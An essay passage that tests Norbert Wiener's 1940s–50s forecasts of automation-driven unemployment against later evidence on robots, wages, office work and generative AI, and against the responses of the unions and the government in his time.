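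Wiener would be right if every industry ended up like farming, and the economist Robert Heilbroner thought this would happen. As Akst recounts, Heilbroner argued in 1966 that total demand must have a ceiling, because families could not keep finding uses for ever larger incomes. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, had forecast an average family income of $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000. He replied that people could think of reasonable ways to spend the money, given a little warning. Simon was too optimistic about incomes but right about spending. Households put much of the money they saved on food and clothing into health care, education and other services, which employ a lot of people.

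Some of this work did not exist when Wiener was writing. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) traced new job titles through decades of census records and estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that had appeared since 1940. Wiener compared the machines he foresaw with the jobs he knew about. He can hardly be blamed for not naming the new jobs, but he could have learned from the first industrial revolution that some would appear.

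### Robots, wages and labor's share

National employment totals can hide a good deal of damage to particular workers and areas. The sociologist Daniel Bell wrote in 1956 that it was "silly" to project a jobless population facing mountains of factory goods, but that many older workers might never again find suitable jobs and some areas might become depressed. Wiener's unstated premise is nearly true for these people and places, since a laid-off machinist of 55 may have no other work nearby that pays a living wage.

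In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured how industrial robots affected employment and wages in the United States. They compared 722 commuting zones, areas in which people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Zones with many car factories were more exposed to robots than zones with many hospitals. Local factories might have bought robots because demand was high or workers were scarce, so the researchers predicted each zone's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and from robot adoption in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to less exposed zones.

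Those are comparisons between places, and the national effect is harder to work out. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers in every zone benefit, so comparing zones doesn't capture that gain. Allowing for trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots lowered national wages by 0.42% and employment by 0.2 percentage points, or very roughly 400,000 jobs. American employment grew by about 27 million over the same period.

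Studies of other countries often find no overall loss:

- **Germany:** Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar method and found that new service jobs fully offset the lost manufacturing jobs. Existing workers often took on new tasks in the same plant, and young people entering the labor market bore most of the cost.
- **Japan:** Daisuke Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, looked at industries in which the robots they needed had become cheaper. These industries and the areas around them bought more robots and also employed more people.
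- **Seventeen countries:** Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work.

Some of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2020) found that French firms that bought robots took on more workers while their competitors shrank, and that the combined effect on jobs was negative. A study of the firms that use robots can therefore show employment rising while a study of the whole industry shows it falling. Exports may also matter, since Japan and Germany sold many of their robot-made cars abroad, and any jobs lost to those exports appear in other countries' figures. Even the most pessimistic of these estimates is tiny compared with what Wiener predicted.

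Wage data support Wiener's prediction more strongly. Akst cites calculations by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009. For men without a high school diploma, the fall was 66%. The share of men outside the labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%. These figures look much like Wiener's prediction that the average man would have little to sell, but automation was only one cause. Imports also closed factories, women and immigrants entered the labor market, and more men retired early. Men without a diploma were also a much larger and more typical group in 1969 than in 2009, so the 66% figure overstates the fall in earnings for any one kind of worker.

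Labor's share of income, the part of national output that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, has fallen as well. Michael Elsby and colleagues (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, put it at about 64% for most of the postwar period and 58% by 2012. They attributed about a third of the drop to the way statisticians treat the self-employed, and thought moving work abroad was a more likely cause of the rest than automation.

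Pay can rise while labor's share falls, because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by that share. If output per worker doubles while the share falls from 64% to 58%, the average wage still rises by 81%. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that the decline in labor's share made workers better off. They estimate that it accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced labor's share raised output by more. Their proof assumes competitive markets, in which firms have to pay workers what they add to output. The result doesn't apply if labor's share fell because a few large employers gained the power to hold wages down.

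### If machines can do every task

All of these ways of avoiding mass unemployment depend on there still being some work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Recent economic models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, drop this assumption and so return to Wiener's premise, but their predictions about the consequences differ.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a huge number of small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below some point in the ranking, and people can do all of them. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one is of limited use without more of the others. In this model, automation raises wages at first, because machines free people to concentrate on the tasks that only people can do, and output rises.

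Eventually too few of those tasks remain to keep human work scarce. Suppose K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor, and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, with capital and labor measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of work. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each of the others gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Human work is scarce and earns a premium as long as K/Φ is larger than L/(1 − Φ). The premium disappears when Φ reaches K/(K + L).

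In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, there is ten times as much capital as labor. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 10/11 of them, or about 91%. At that threshold, a worker earns exactly what he would have earned with no machines at all, even though 9% of tasks still need a person. The illustration holds the amount of capital fixed. If owners keep building more of it, the threshold moves up, so wages depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

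Whether wages rise or collapse depends on how many hard tasks there are. If there are always enough harder ones, wages can rise forever, much as they have for the past century. If difficulty has an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. If this takes twenty years, Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but many hard tasks remain, and wages recover once there is enough new capital. This is fairly close to what Wiener described in 1954, a disastrous transition followed by a better long run.

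New jobs offer less protection in this case than they did in the twentieth century. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. The occupation was new, but the work consists of reading, writing, judging the result and trying again, all of which people could already do. A new job is safe from machines only if it requires something machines can't do. People might also choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

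Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from something very like Wiener's second step but reaches a happier conclusion. In this model, AGI is the knowledge of how to do any work with computing power. Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, a worker can earn at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, the accountant can earn up to $40. Wiener assumed that the cost of the machine would fall below what a person can live on. Restrepo argues that replacing a person always has some cost, because the computing power has other valuable uses.

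As computing power grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero, but total wages do not fall below their old level. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. They would produce more there than the rest of the economy lost by their leaving, so total output would rise. But in a competitive economy nobody can raise total output by rearranging who does what, so total wages cannot have fallen. This protects workers as a group, but an individual accountant's wage can still fall sharply if replacing her takes little computing power.

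The proof also assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would have to outbid data centers for land and energy. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help to expand the supply of both. He also shows that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would not fall, though someone who owns no land could still lose income. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a much more pessimistic argument from Barnett (2025), that each additional worker adds less to output, so a large increase in AI labor could push human wages below subsistence while the economy grows by 25% a year or more. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce resources such as minerals make the outlook for wages worse. The disagreement is largely over how scarce land, energy and materials would be, which neither the history of automation nor the models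 can settle.

Even the pessimistic models don't produce the depression Wiener predicted. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output grows about ten times as fast as usual while wages collapse. Everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, though in practice many people would be unemployed if that wage fell below the legal minimum or below what they would accept. Wiener expected industries to fail along with their workers, presumably because they would run out of customers, but in these models the people who own the machines are the customers.

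## Office work and professional work

Wiener expected the new machines to reach offices as well as factory floors, writing in the 1954 text of *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". In his example, the office of an automatic factory, the machines on the floor would send their cost figures straight to the computer, and people would enter other data from time to time. Letters from outside were harder to handle, but he thought customers and suppliers could send much of their correspondence on punched cards, or "extremely low-grade labor" could copy it onto cards. Machines could then do the rest, including a good part of the work of the filing system and the company library.

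Wiener's description fits an office in 2026 quite well. A customer who fills in a web form does what he wanted his correspondents to do with punched cards, and the order can go through billing and stock control without anyone retyping it. He was also right about the copying, since data entry employed hundreds of thousands of people for decades before online forms and scanners replaced most of it.

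In a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), Wiener wrote that skilled scientists and administrators might survive automation, as some skilled craftsmen had before them, but people "of mediocre attainments or less" would not. The precedent isn't very reassuring, because craftsmen had fared so differently that a scientist in 1948 couldn't tell what to expect. Dressmakers survived as a small trade while factories clothed everyone else, but mechanics multiplied because the new machines kept breaking down.

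### Judgments of a low level

Wiener wrote that the second industrial revolution would reach "all labor performing judgments of a low level". He never defined the phrase, but in his examples it means judgments that somebody can write down beforehand as rules. In factories too dangerous for many people to work in, he wanted engineers to decide in advance what to do in an emergency and put the policy on tape, much as a railroad signal tower has its safe combinations of signals and switches built in. Another example is the quality inspector's rule for stopping the line. He exempted work so varied that nearly every job would need a new tape.

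Half a century later, economists based a theory of computers and wages on nearly the same test. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if people can do it but can't explain how. Bookkeeping, calculation, a bank teller's repetitive transactions and repetitive assembly are routine in this sense. Non-routine tasks include manual work such as cleaning and driving a truck, as well as medical diagnosis and managing people.

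Their model is small enough to give in full. Output is

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β,

where R is routine labor, C is computing power, N is non-routine labor, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are interchangeable, a routine worker can earn only what the equivalent computing power costs. This is the second step of Wiener's slave-labor argument. But cheaper computing also raises the value of non-routine labor, which now has more routine work to build on. If β is ½, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the non-routine wage. Everyone in the model can do some of both kinds of work, so as the two wages move apart, more people switch.

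To test this, the three economists used government descriptions of what each occupation involved from 1960 to 1998. Routine work shrank most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. They estimated that the change in tasks explained about 60% of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in the work done within occupations that kept the same name, such as secretary.

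Wiener's test, whether anyone can write down the rule, holds up well against this theory, but his ranking of people by attainment doesn't follow from it. Cleaning hotel rooms requires few qualifications, yet nobody in the twentieth century managed to write rules that would let a machine clean an ordinary one. Preparing a tax return takes training, but most of the work is applying written rules.

### Clerks, typists, bookkeepers and tellers

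Clerical employment roughly doubled during the ten to twenty years that Wiener expected the new machines to need to come into wide use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 8 million clerical workers in the United States in 1950 and about 15 million in 1974, a rise from about one worker in eight to more than one in six. Large companies were already using computers for payrolls and bills in the 1950s, but they kept hiring clerks because a growing economy generated more paperwork than the machines could handle. The clerical share peaked around 1980 and has since fallen to roughly one in eight, though changes in job categories make the comparison loose.

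Wiener was far too cautious about the prospects of scientists and administrators, who did much better than survive. The share of American workers who were managers or professionals rose from about a sixth in 1950 to more than four in ten by the early 2020s.

Individual clerical jobs fared very differently, which the totals do not show. Typists came closest to what Wiener described, falling from about 900,000 in 1983 to only about 40,000 by the early 2020s. Word processing made mistakes easy to fix, so the people who wrote the letters began typing them as well, and the computer did not take over much of the typist's judgment. Wiener would not have predicted that the typing would pass to managers and professionals, who stood higher in his ranking.

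Bookkeeping is highly routine work, yet the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell only from about 2 million in 1983 to about 1.6 million. Software does the arithmetic and posts the entries, but a person still has to find out what a payment was for and track down missing receipts.

Bank teller jobs survived automation for a surprisingly long time. The cash machine checks the customer's identity and balance and counts out the money, which is the sort of judgment Wiener had in mind. Bessen found that the average American city branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Smaller staffs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities, which nearly offset the loss of tellers per branch. The number of tellers fell later, from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 in 2023, once people could bank on their phones and had less reason to visit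 a branch. Wiener was right that the jobs would decline and reasonably right about the cause, but he expected it about forty years too early.

### Manual service work

By 1954 Wiener thought the first industrial revolution had already displaced laborers who had only physical power to sell. He wrote that such a laborer could at best be "a sort of gleaner after the bulldozer".

Cleaners, cooks and home health aides do physical work, but they are not paid mainly for their strength. A home health aide has to notice that a patient is unsteady, catch her before she falls and calm her down afterwards. David Autor and David Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market*, found that service occupations like these grew as routine jobs shrank. Between 1980 and 2005, service occupations' share of the hours worked by Americans without a college education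 rose by more than half. Economists call this pattern polarization because jobs grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle.

Wiener expected machines to replace the least skilled workers first and then move up. For several decades, though, they did the most damage to people like the clerk with a high school diploma and a steady office job. He was also wrong that people of modest attainments would have nothing to sell, but many of them ended up in service jobs that pay badly, partly because so many people can do them.

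### Young workers in exposed occupations

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, is the first serious test of the top of Wiener's ranking. Non-routine office work had been protected from automation because programmers had to write out the rules and each new job needed an expensive new tape. A language model instead picks up patterns from enormous numbers of examples, and a user can give it a new job in a sentence or two.

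The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

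Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of general job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

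Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them over the period, as did workers nearly everywhere else. Base pay barely changed with exposure, although the records exclude bonuses and stock, which are a significant part of pay in some of these jobs.

What people use AI for also matters. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its model Claude, separating requests to do a task outright from requests for help with it. The payroll researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in requests to do tasks outright went with about 10% lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25. The association shrank steadily with age and almost vanished for people over 40, for whom more requests for help went with slightly faster growth. It's hard to see why interest rates or a slump in technology hiring would produce this pattern.

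None of this proves that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim it did. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but the figure drops to 9 after adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees. That adjustment is hard to interpret because it removes a real source of error if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, but removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure if language models are best at what colleges teach.

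The exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, so AI could account for at most about 17. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, and the smaller figure can't be distinguished from zero. The payroll sample leans toward big firms and exposed occupations, so it may exaggerate the national gap. However, the national comparison stops in 2024, and the gap in the payroll data has grown since.

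### Studies that find little effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines whether AI is keeping graduates out of work, using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who had left school and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

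They found no spike, and unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure did not rise significantly either.

This result and the payroll study's could easily both be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a research analyst and is waiting tables counts as employed in the household survey, but as one fewer analyst in the payroll data. At the ADP firms, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. If both studies are right, graduates still have something to sell, but fewer of them can get the jobs they studied for.

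French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations. Terminations have also fallen, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. It seems unlikely that hiring slowed in the same way by coincidence in two countries with such different labor laws, but technology and interest rates changed together in both, so their effects are hard to separate.

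In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no effect on employment but estimated that heavy AI use reduced real wage growth by 6.7%. The reduction was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant reduction for top earners. This result fits Wiener's ranking best, but it is also the one I would trust least on its own. Low-paid service workers got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, and these were fading by 2023. In a comparison of pay before and after that year, the end of those raises could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

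### How much people use it

Small effects are less surprising when so many workers hardly use AI. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers do not use it regularly for their jobs. Another 9% say that AI saves them eight hours a week or more, and this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved.

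The savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. AI users are also more likely to have good jobs already (Jones, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, 2026). Frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, though most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

The people near the top of Wiener's ranking are getting the most out of AI, but their jobs aren't necessarily safe. Someone who finishes forty hours of work in thirty-two can do the work of one and a quarter people. Whether an employer then wants more such people or fewer depends on how much extra work its customers will buy, as it did with cloth and cars.

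### Call centers

Call centers fit Wiener's idea of low-level judgment well, since many agents work from a script. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

In middle-income countries, call center employment used to move in step with other office and administrative jobs. After the release of ChatGPT it stalled or declined, while the rest of white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in office work does not explain the fall. Of the workers who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% reached technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

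The Philippines, which does much of this work for foreign companies, is a partial exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, though entry-level openings are the weak point, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry also does information technology and back-office work, so it can grow even if fewer people answer phones. And although the occupation clearly fits Wiener's test, the 5.3% drop in nearly three years is far from its end.

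### Skill and experience

The newest evidence on individual occupations seems to fit Wiener's predictions fairly well. In the payroll study, tellers, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks have relatively high exposure to AI, while financial managers and lawyers have low exposure compared with other people who can work from home. Software developers are an exception, because they are skilled but their work is among the most exposed.

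Wiener's prediction that automation would hurt people of mediocre attainments also fits poorly with the evidence on age. A 23-year-old with a new degree has more attainments, in the usual sense, than most of the population, yet young people in jobs exposed to AI are the ones whose employment has fallen behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models replace codified knowledge, which can be taught through textbooks and written procedures, and make tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice, more valuable. In their data, entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. Only the second pattern remains significant after an adjustment for education.

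Wiener thought a machine could take over a judgment once somebody had written down the rule for it. A language model can often do so once enough people have written about the subject, even if nobody has ever stated a rule. A degree is good evidence that someone has mastered the written part of a subject.

Older workers may have done well simply because they already had jobs. Fairlie and Wu point out that firms may respond to a new technology by cutting hiring before they lay anyone off. In that case, experience protects a 45-year-old accountant only until she has to look for another job. In the payroll records, starting pay for older people hired into exposed jobs rose slightly faster than for those hired into other jobs. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because employers who had stopped valuing experience would probably not pay more for it. A recession, when firms do lay people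 off, would be a much better test.

Experience may also protect lower-paid workers less. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, exposed workers up to age 30 have fallen behind too. Wiener's ranking may therefore be partly right about who benefits from experience, though it is wrong about new graduates.

Mathematicians are a harder case for Wiener, since they are among the clearest examples of the skilled scientists he thought might survive. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026, after AI had solved several well-known problems. In the survey, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before October 6, when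 OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

The survey, which Brandenberger and colleagues call an informal temperature check, spread through department mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. It measures expectations, and nobody yet knows how many respondents will leave or fail to find posts. Some thought AI might increase demand for mathematicians to make sense of all the new proofs. Others said they might leave because they didn't enjoy doing mathematics with AI, a reason unrelated to demand for their work.

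Several respondents were worried about money. One imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. Another had earned a first publication, and found a mentor for the rest of the PhD, by doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student who was generalizing an earlier paper. AI could now do those calculations easily, but the respondent still wanted professors to give such problems to students. Wiener's ranking doesn't account for how scientists become skilled, which most of them did through work that a machine can now do.

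## What Wiener asked of unions, managers and governments

Wiener wanted someone to act on his warning about unemployment, and he approached the labor unions first. As a young journalist in Boston, he had covered the textile strikes in Lawrence, Massachusetts. According to Noble, Wiener said this work made him sympathetic to the labor movement.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that he had talked to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation that included the car workers' union. They listened intelligently and sympathetically, but neither he nor they could get any further. Wiener blamed the way unions found their leaders. Officials usually went straight from a demanding factory job to a demanding union job. They learned to handle grievances and wage disputes but never had time to study the technical and economic questions on which Wiener thought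 the existence of labor depended. People who had studied these questions seldom wanted a union career, and the unions were not keen to have them. Wiener's CIO contacts agreed, and he thought the same was true in England.

Noble writes that in the spring of 1949 Philip Alger, of General Electric's industrial controls department in Schenectady, asked Wiener for advice on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to hold a machine at a chosen position or speed. In May Edward Lynch invited Wiener to lecture to the company's control engineers at Lynn, Massachusetts. Wiener refused both men, as he had refused the missile engineer two years earlier, but he knew General Electric could find other advisers. He contacted a research staffer he knew, and then an official of the typographers' union, who was too busy with immediate disputes to pay much attention.

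### The letter to Walter Reuther

On August 13, 1949, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). The letter is now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949). He told Reuther that he would have advised the company to build a small, inexpensive, fast computer that controls machinery by feedback. He said it would lead to "the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line, in Reuther's own industry, as his example. He expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, the same estimate as in his later book, or in two years if a war took workers out of the factories.

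Wiener asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to form a policy, and suggested two. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines itself and putting the profits into an organization for the benefit of labor. Or it could suppress the ideas completely. He would loyally support either course and wanted no payment. He offered to explain his technical and social ideas, and to send the relevant chapters of *The Human Use of Human Beings* before publication.

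If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener planned to look for an industrial group with an honest and liberal labor policy. He admitted he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust with the machines and strong enough to keep control of them.

Reuther replied by telegram four days later that he was "deeply interested" and wanted to talk as soon as the union finished its negotiations with Ford. He asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit. Noble reprints the telegram after the letter in *Progress without People* (1995).

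Those negotiations were about pensions. The UAW won an employer-paid pension at Ford in 1949, then struck Chrysler for 104 days to get the same, and General Motors followed in 1950, according to MotorCities. The Walter P. Reuther Library holds correspondence between Wiener and Reuther from 1949 to 1952. In July 1950, a month into the Korean War, Wiener warned Reuther that certain businessmen and military men saw preparation for war as a chance to get rid of unions for good. The union never went into the computer business or tried to suppress the machines.

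A busy bargaining calendar explains a delay of about a year, but the proposals themselves were a bigger problem. Wiener had warned Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air", so suppressing them would fail and any electrical company could compete with a union-owned manufacturer. The union could not have charged much more than its competitors.

Most of the money also came from using the machines rather than selling them. *Automation* (Robins, 1955), a survey by a Trotskyist critic of Reuther, reports a Buick representative's boast that one machine costing about $350,000 had replaced 17 others. If the change eliminated 16 operators who each cost Buick $5,000 a year, Buick would save $80,000 every year, while a union-owned manufacturer with a 10% profit margin would earn $35,000 once. To get most of the gains for its members, the union would have had to own car factories or bargain for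 a share of the car companies' savings, and it already knew how to bargain.

Wiener's phrase about stealing a march still appeals to some people in the labor movement. Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018) takes it up, but proposes that unions steer automation rather than organize the robot tax that Wiener "seems to suggest". His letter to Reuther, however, proposes ownership and does not mention a tax.

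### Quick profits

Wiener wrote in 1954 that industrialists had "very few inhibitions" about taking all the profit out of an industry and then "letting the public pick up the pieces", as had happened in lumber and mining. With automation, he predicted, the owner would collect the savings on wages at once, while workers, their towns and the taxpayer would bear the cost of the lost jobs. He saw nothing in the industrial tradition to stop an owner from making a quick profit and getting out before the crash reached him.

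Wiener was right about the motive. Robins reports that a Ford spokesman said labor savings would pay for modernizing the company's Cleveland plant within a year. The UAW quoted another industry spokesman, from *Fortune*, who did not think companies were consciously trying to ease their workers' burden or raise their standard of living. He said these changes "take care of themselves".

An owner with better intentions would still have had to think about his competitors. The social scientist Donald Michael draws on Wiener's work in *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), a report on automation and computers. He quotes an official of a big electrical company who said the only questions left were how far and how fast to automate. Michael also lists some attractions for managers that have little to do with the cost of labor. With fewer employees, for example, they would have fewer long coffee breaks and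 union negotiations to deal with.

By 1954, two business meetings had made Wiener less pessimistic. He was delighted that many of the managers accepted a duty to use the machines for people's leisure and spiritual life, rather than "merely for profits". One of the meetings may have been a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management in Manhattan, around 1950, where he was the guest of honor. TIME reported that the businessmen, who used to dismiss him as an alarmist, no longer laughed.

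The replies at that dinner are weaker evidence of a change of heart than Wiener's account suggests. A vice president of Remington Rand said the company's UNIVAC computer could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. He did not say how many clerks it would replace, and was confident that people would accept it gradually, as they had accepted other new tools. Luther Gulick, who spoke of management's responsibilities, ran the Institute of Public Administration and was not an industrialist. He estimated that machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 workers, and would replace about 7.5 million people within ten years. The vice president had an obvious interest in sounding calm, but he was closer to the truth. American employment rose by nearly 7 million over roughly the next decade.

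### Layoff pay and retraining

By 1955 Wiener could no longer have called union leaders unprepared. The UAW had published a report on automation with its own figures, including an estimate that one man would do the work of at least five. The CIO held a conference at which Reuther and six other union officials spoke alongside a senator and academics from MIT and Georgia Tech. Fourth International, the magazine that published Robins, noted that no one spoke for industry and that the conference's main purpose was to press for a congressional investigation.

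TIME's *Automation* reported that Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called fears of mass unemployment "just plain silly". He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had grown by 79% between 1940 and 1950 even though more people had dial phones. This was a fair answer to a forecast of immediate disaster, but telephone operator jobs have since almost disappeared.

The UAW wanted the companies and the government to retrain displaced workers, and all workers to share in the gains from higher productivity. Its main demand, for which it was ready to strike, was a guaranteed annual wage. Computers and Automation reported in May 1955 that the union was asking General Motors, which had 325,000 production workers, to guarantee 52 weeks of pay, coordinated with state unemployment benefits.

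In June Ford and then General Motors agreed to about half of this, in the form of supplementary unemployment benefits. The companies put five cents into a fund for every hour worked. The fund topped up state benefits to 65% of a laid-off worker's take-home pay for four weeks and 60% for up to 22 more. A worker who normally took home $80 a week and received $35 from the state got $17 a week from the fund at first and then $13.

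The plan was good for a worker whose factory closed for a few months, but the fund was far too small for the displacement the UAW had described. Over a year of 2,000 hours, the company paid in $100 per worker, or $500 for a group of five. If a machine then replaced four of them, their full benefits at the rates above would total $1,416. After 26 weeks the four would get nothing more from the fund, though their jobs would still be gone. Robins thought a much shorter working week would spread the remaining jobs among more workers, and complained that Reuther wasn't asking for one.

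He also pointed out that automation weakens a union by reducing its membership in the plants. It can also weaken strikes, leaving the union with less bargaining power when its members need more. Noble's sources include a 1962 trade journal article, written during a refinery strike, whose headline suggested that the plant could run with "still fewer men".

Dockworkers on the West Coast had bargained earlier, while employers still needed their cooperation. In 1960 their union agreed to stop obstructing new machinery, and the employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years toward early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Nothing else in the period came closer to Wiener's idea of securing the profits for labor, although the employers still owned the machines.

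The federal government took up retraining with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. Congress meant it largely for experienced workers who had lost their jobs to machines. As the economy recovered, many of them found work without retraining, and officials moved the program toward young people and the poor. The economist Orley Ashenfelter later studied people who started training in 1964. Just after the course, the men earned $150 to $500 a year more than they would have otherwise, and after five years the gain was perhaps half that. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, and their gain seemed to last. These gains were useful for a short course, but they would not have replaced a skilled machinist's lost wages.

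### The Triple Revolution and the national commission

In 1963 George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the federation that the CIO had joined, told its convention that automation was "rapidly becoming a curse to our society". TIME's *Smash the Machines* found this strange when 70 million Americans had work. The Harvard Crimson (1963) gave the average age of the federation's executive council as 63, but thought union leaders had never agreed so widely about their problems. Wiener had worried that union leaders would not understand the danger. By 1963 they arguably overestimated it, and they still had no remedy large enough for the problem they feared.

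Historians have explained this in other ways. Noble (1995) argues that union officials, politicians on the left and intellectuals failed to support workers who resisted technological progress because they believed it was inevitable and good. Resnikoff, in *Labor's End*, similarly argues that some of labor's strongest allies excused faster and heavier work in the name of progress, and that political leaders stopped treating the workplace as a political issue. These explanations fit the later record better than Wiener's, since the UAW was well informed by 1955 but still bargained mainly over compensation. But resistance was also risky in an industry where a competitor could install the same machines.

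A more radical proposal came from outside the unions. On March 22, 1964, four days after Wiener died, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the word Michael had coined from Wiener's cybernetics to cover automation and computers. The signers argued that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. They also wanted public works, better schools and planning to manage the transition.

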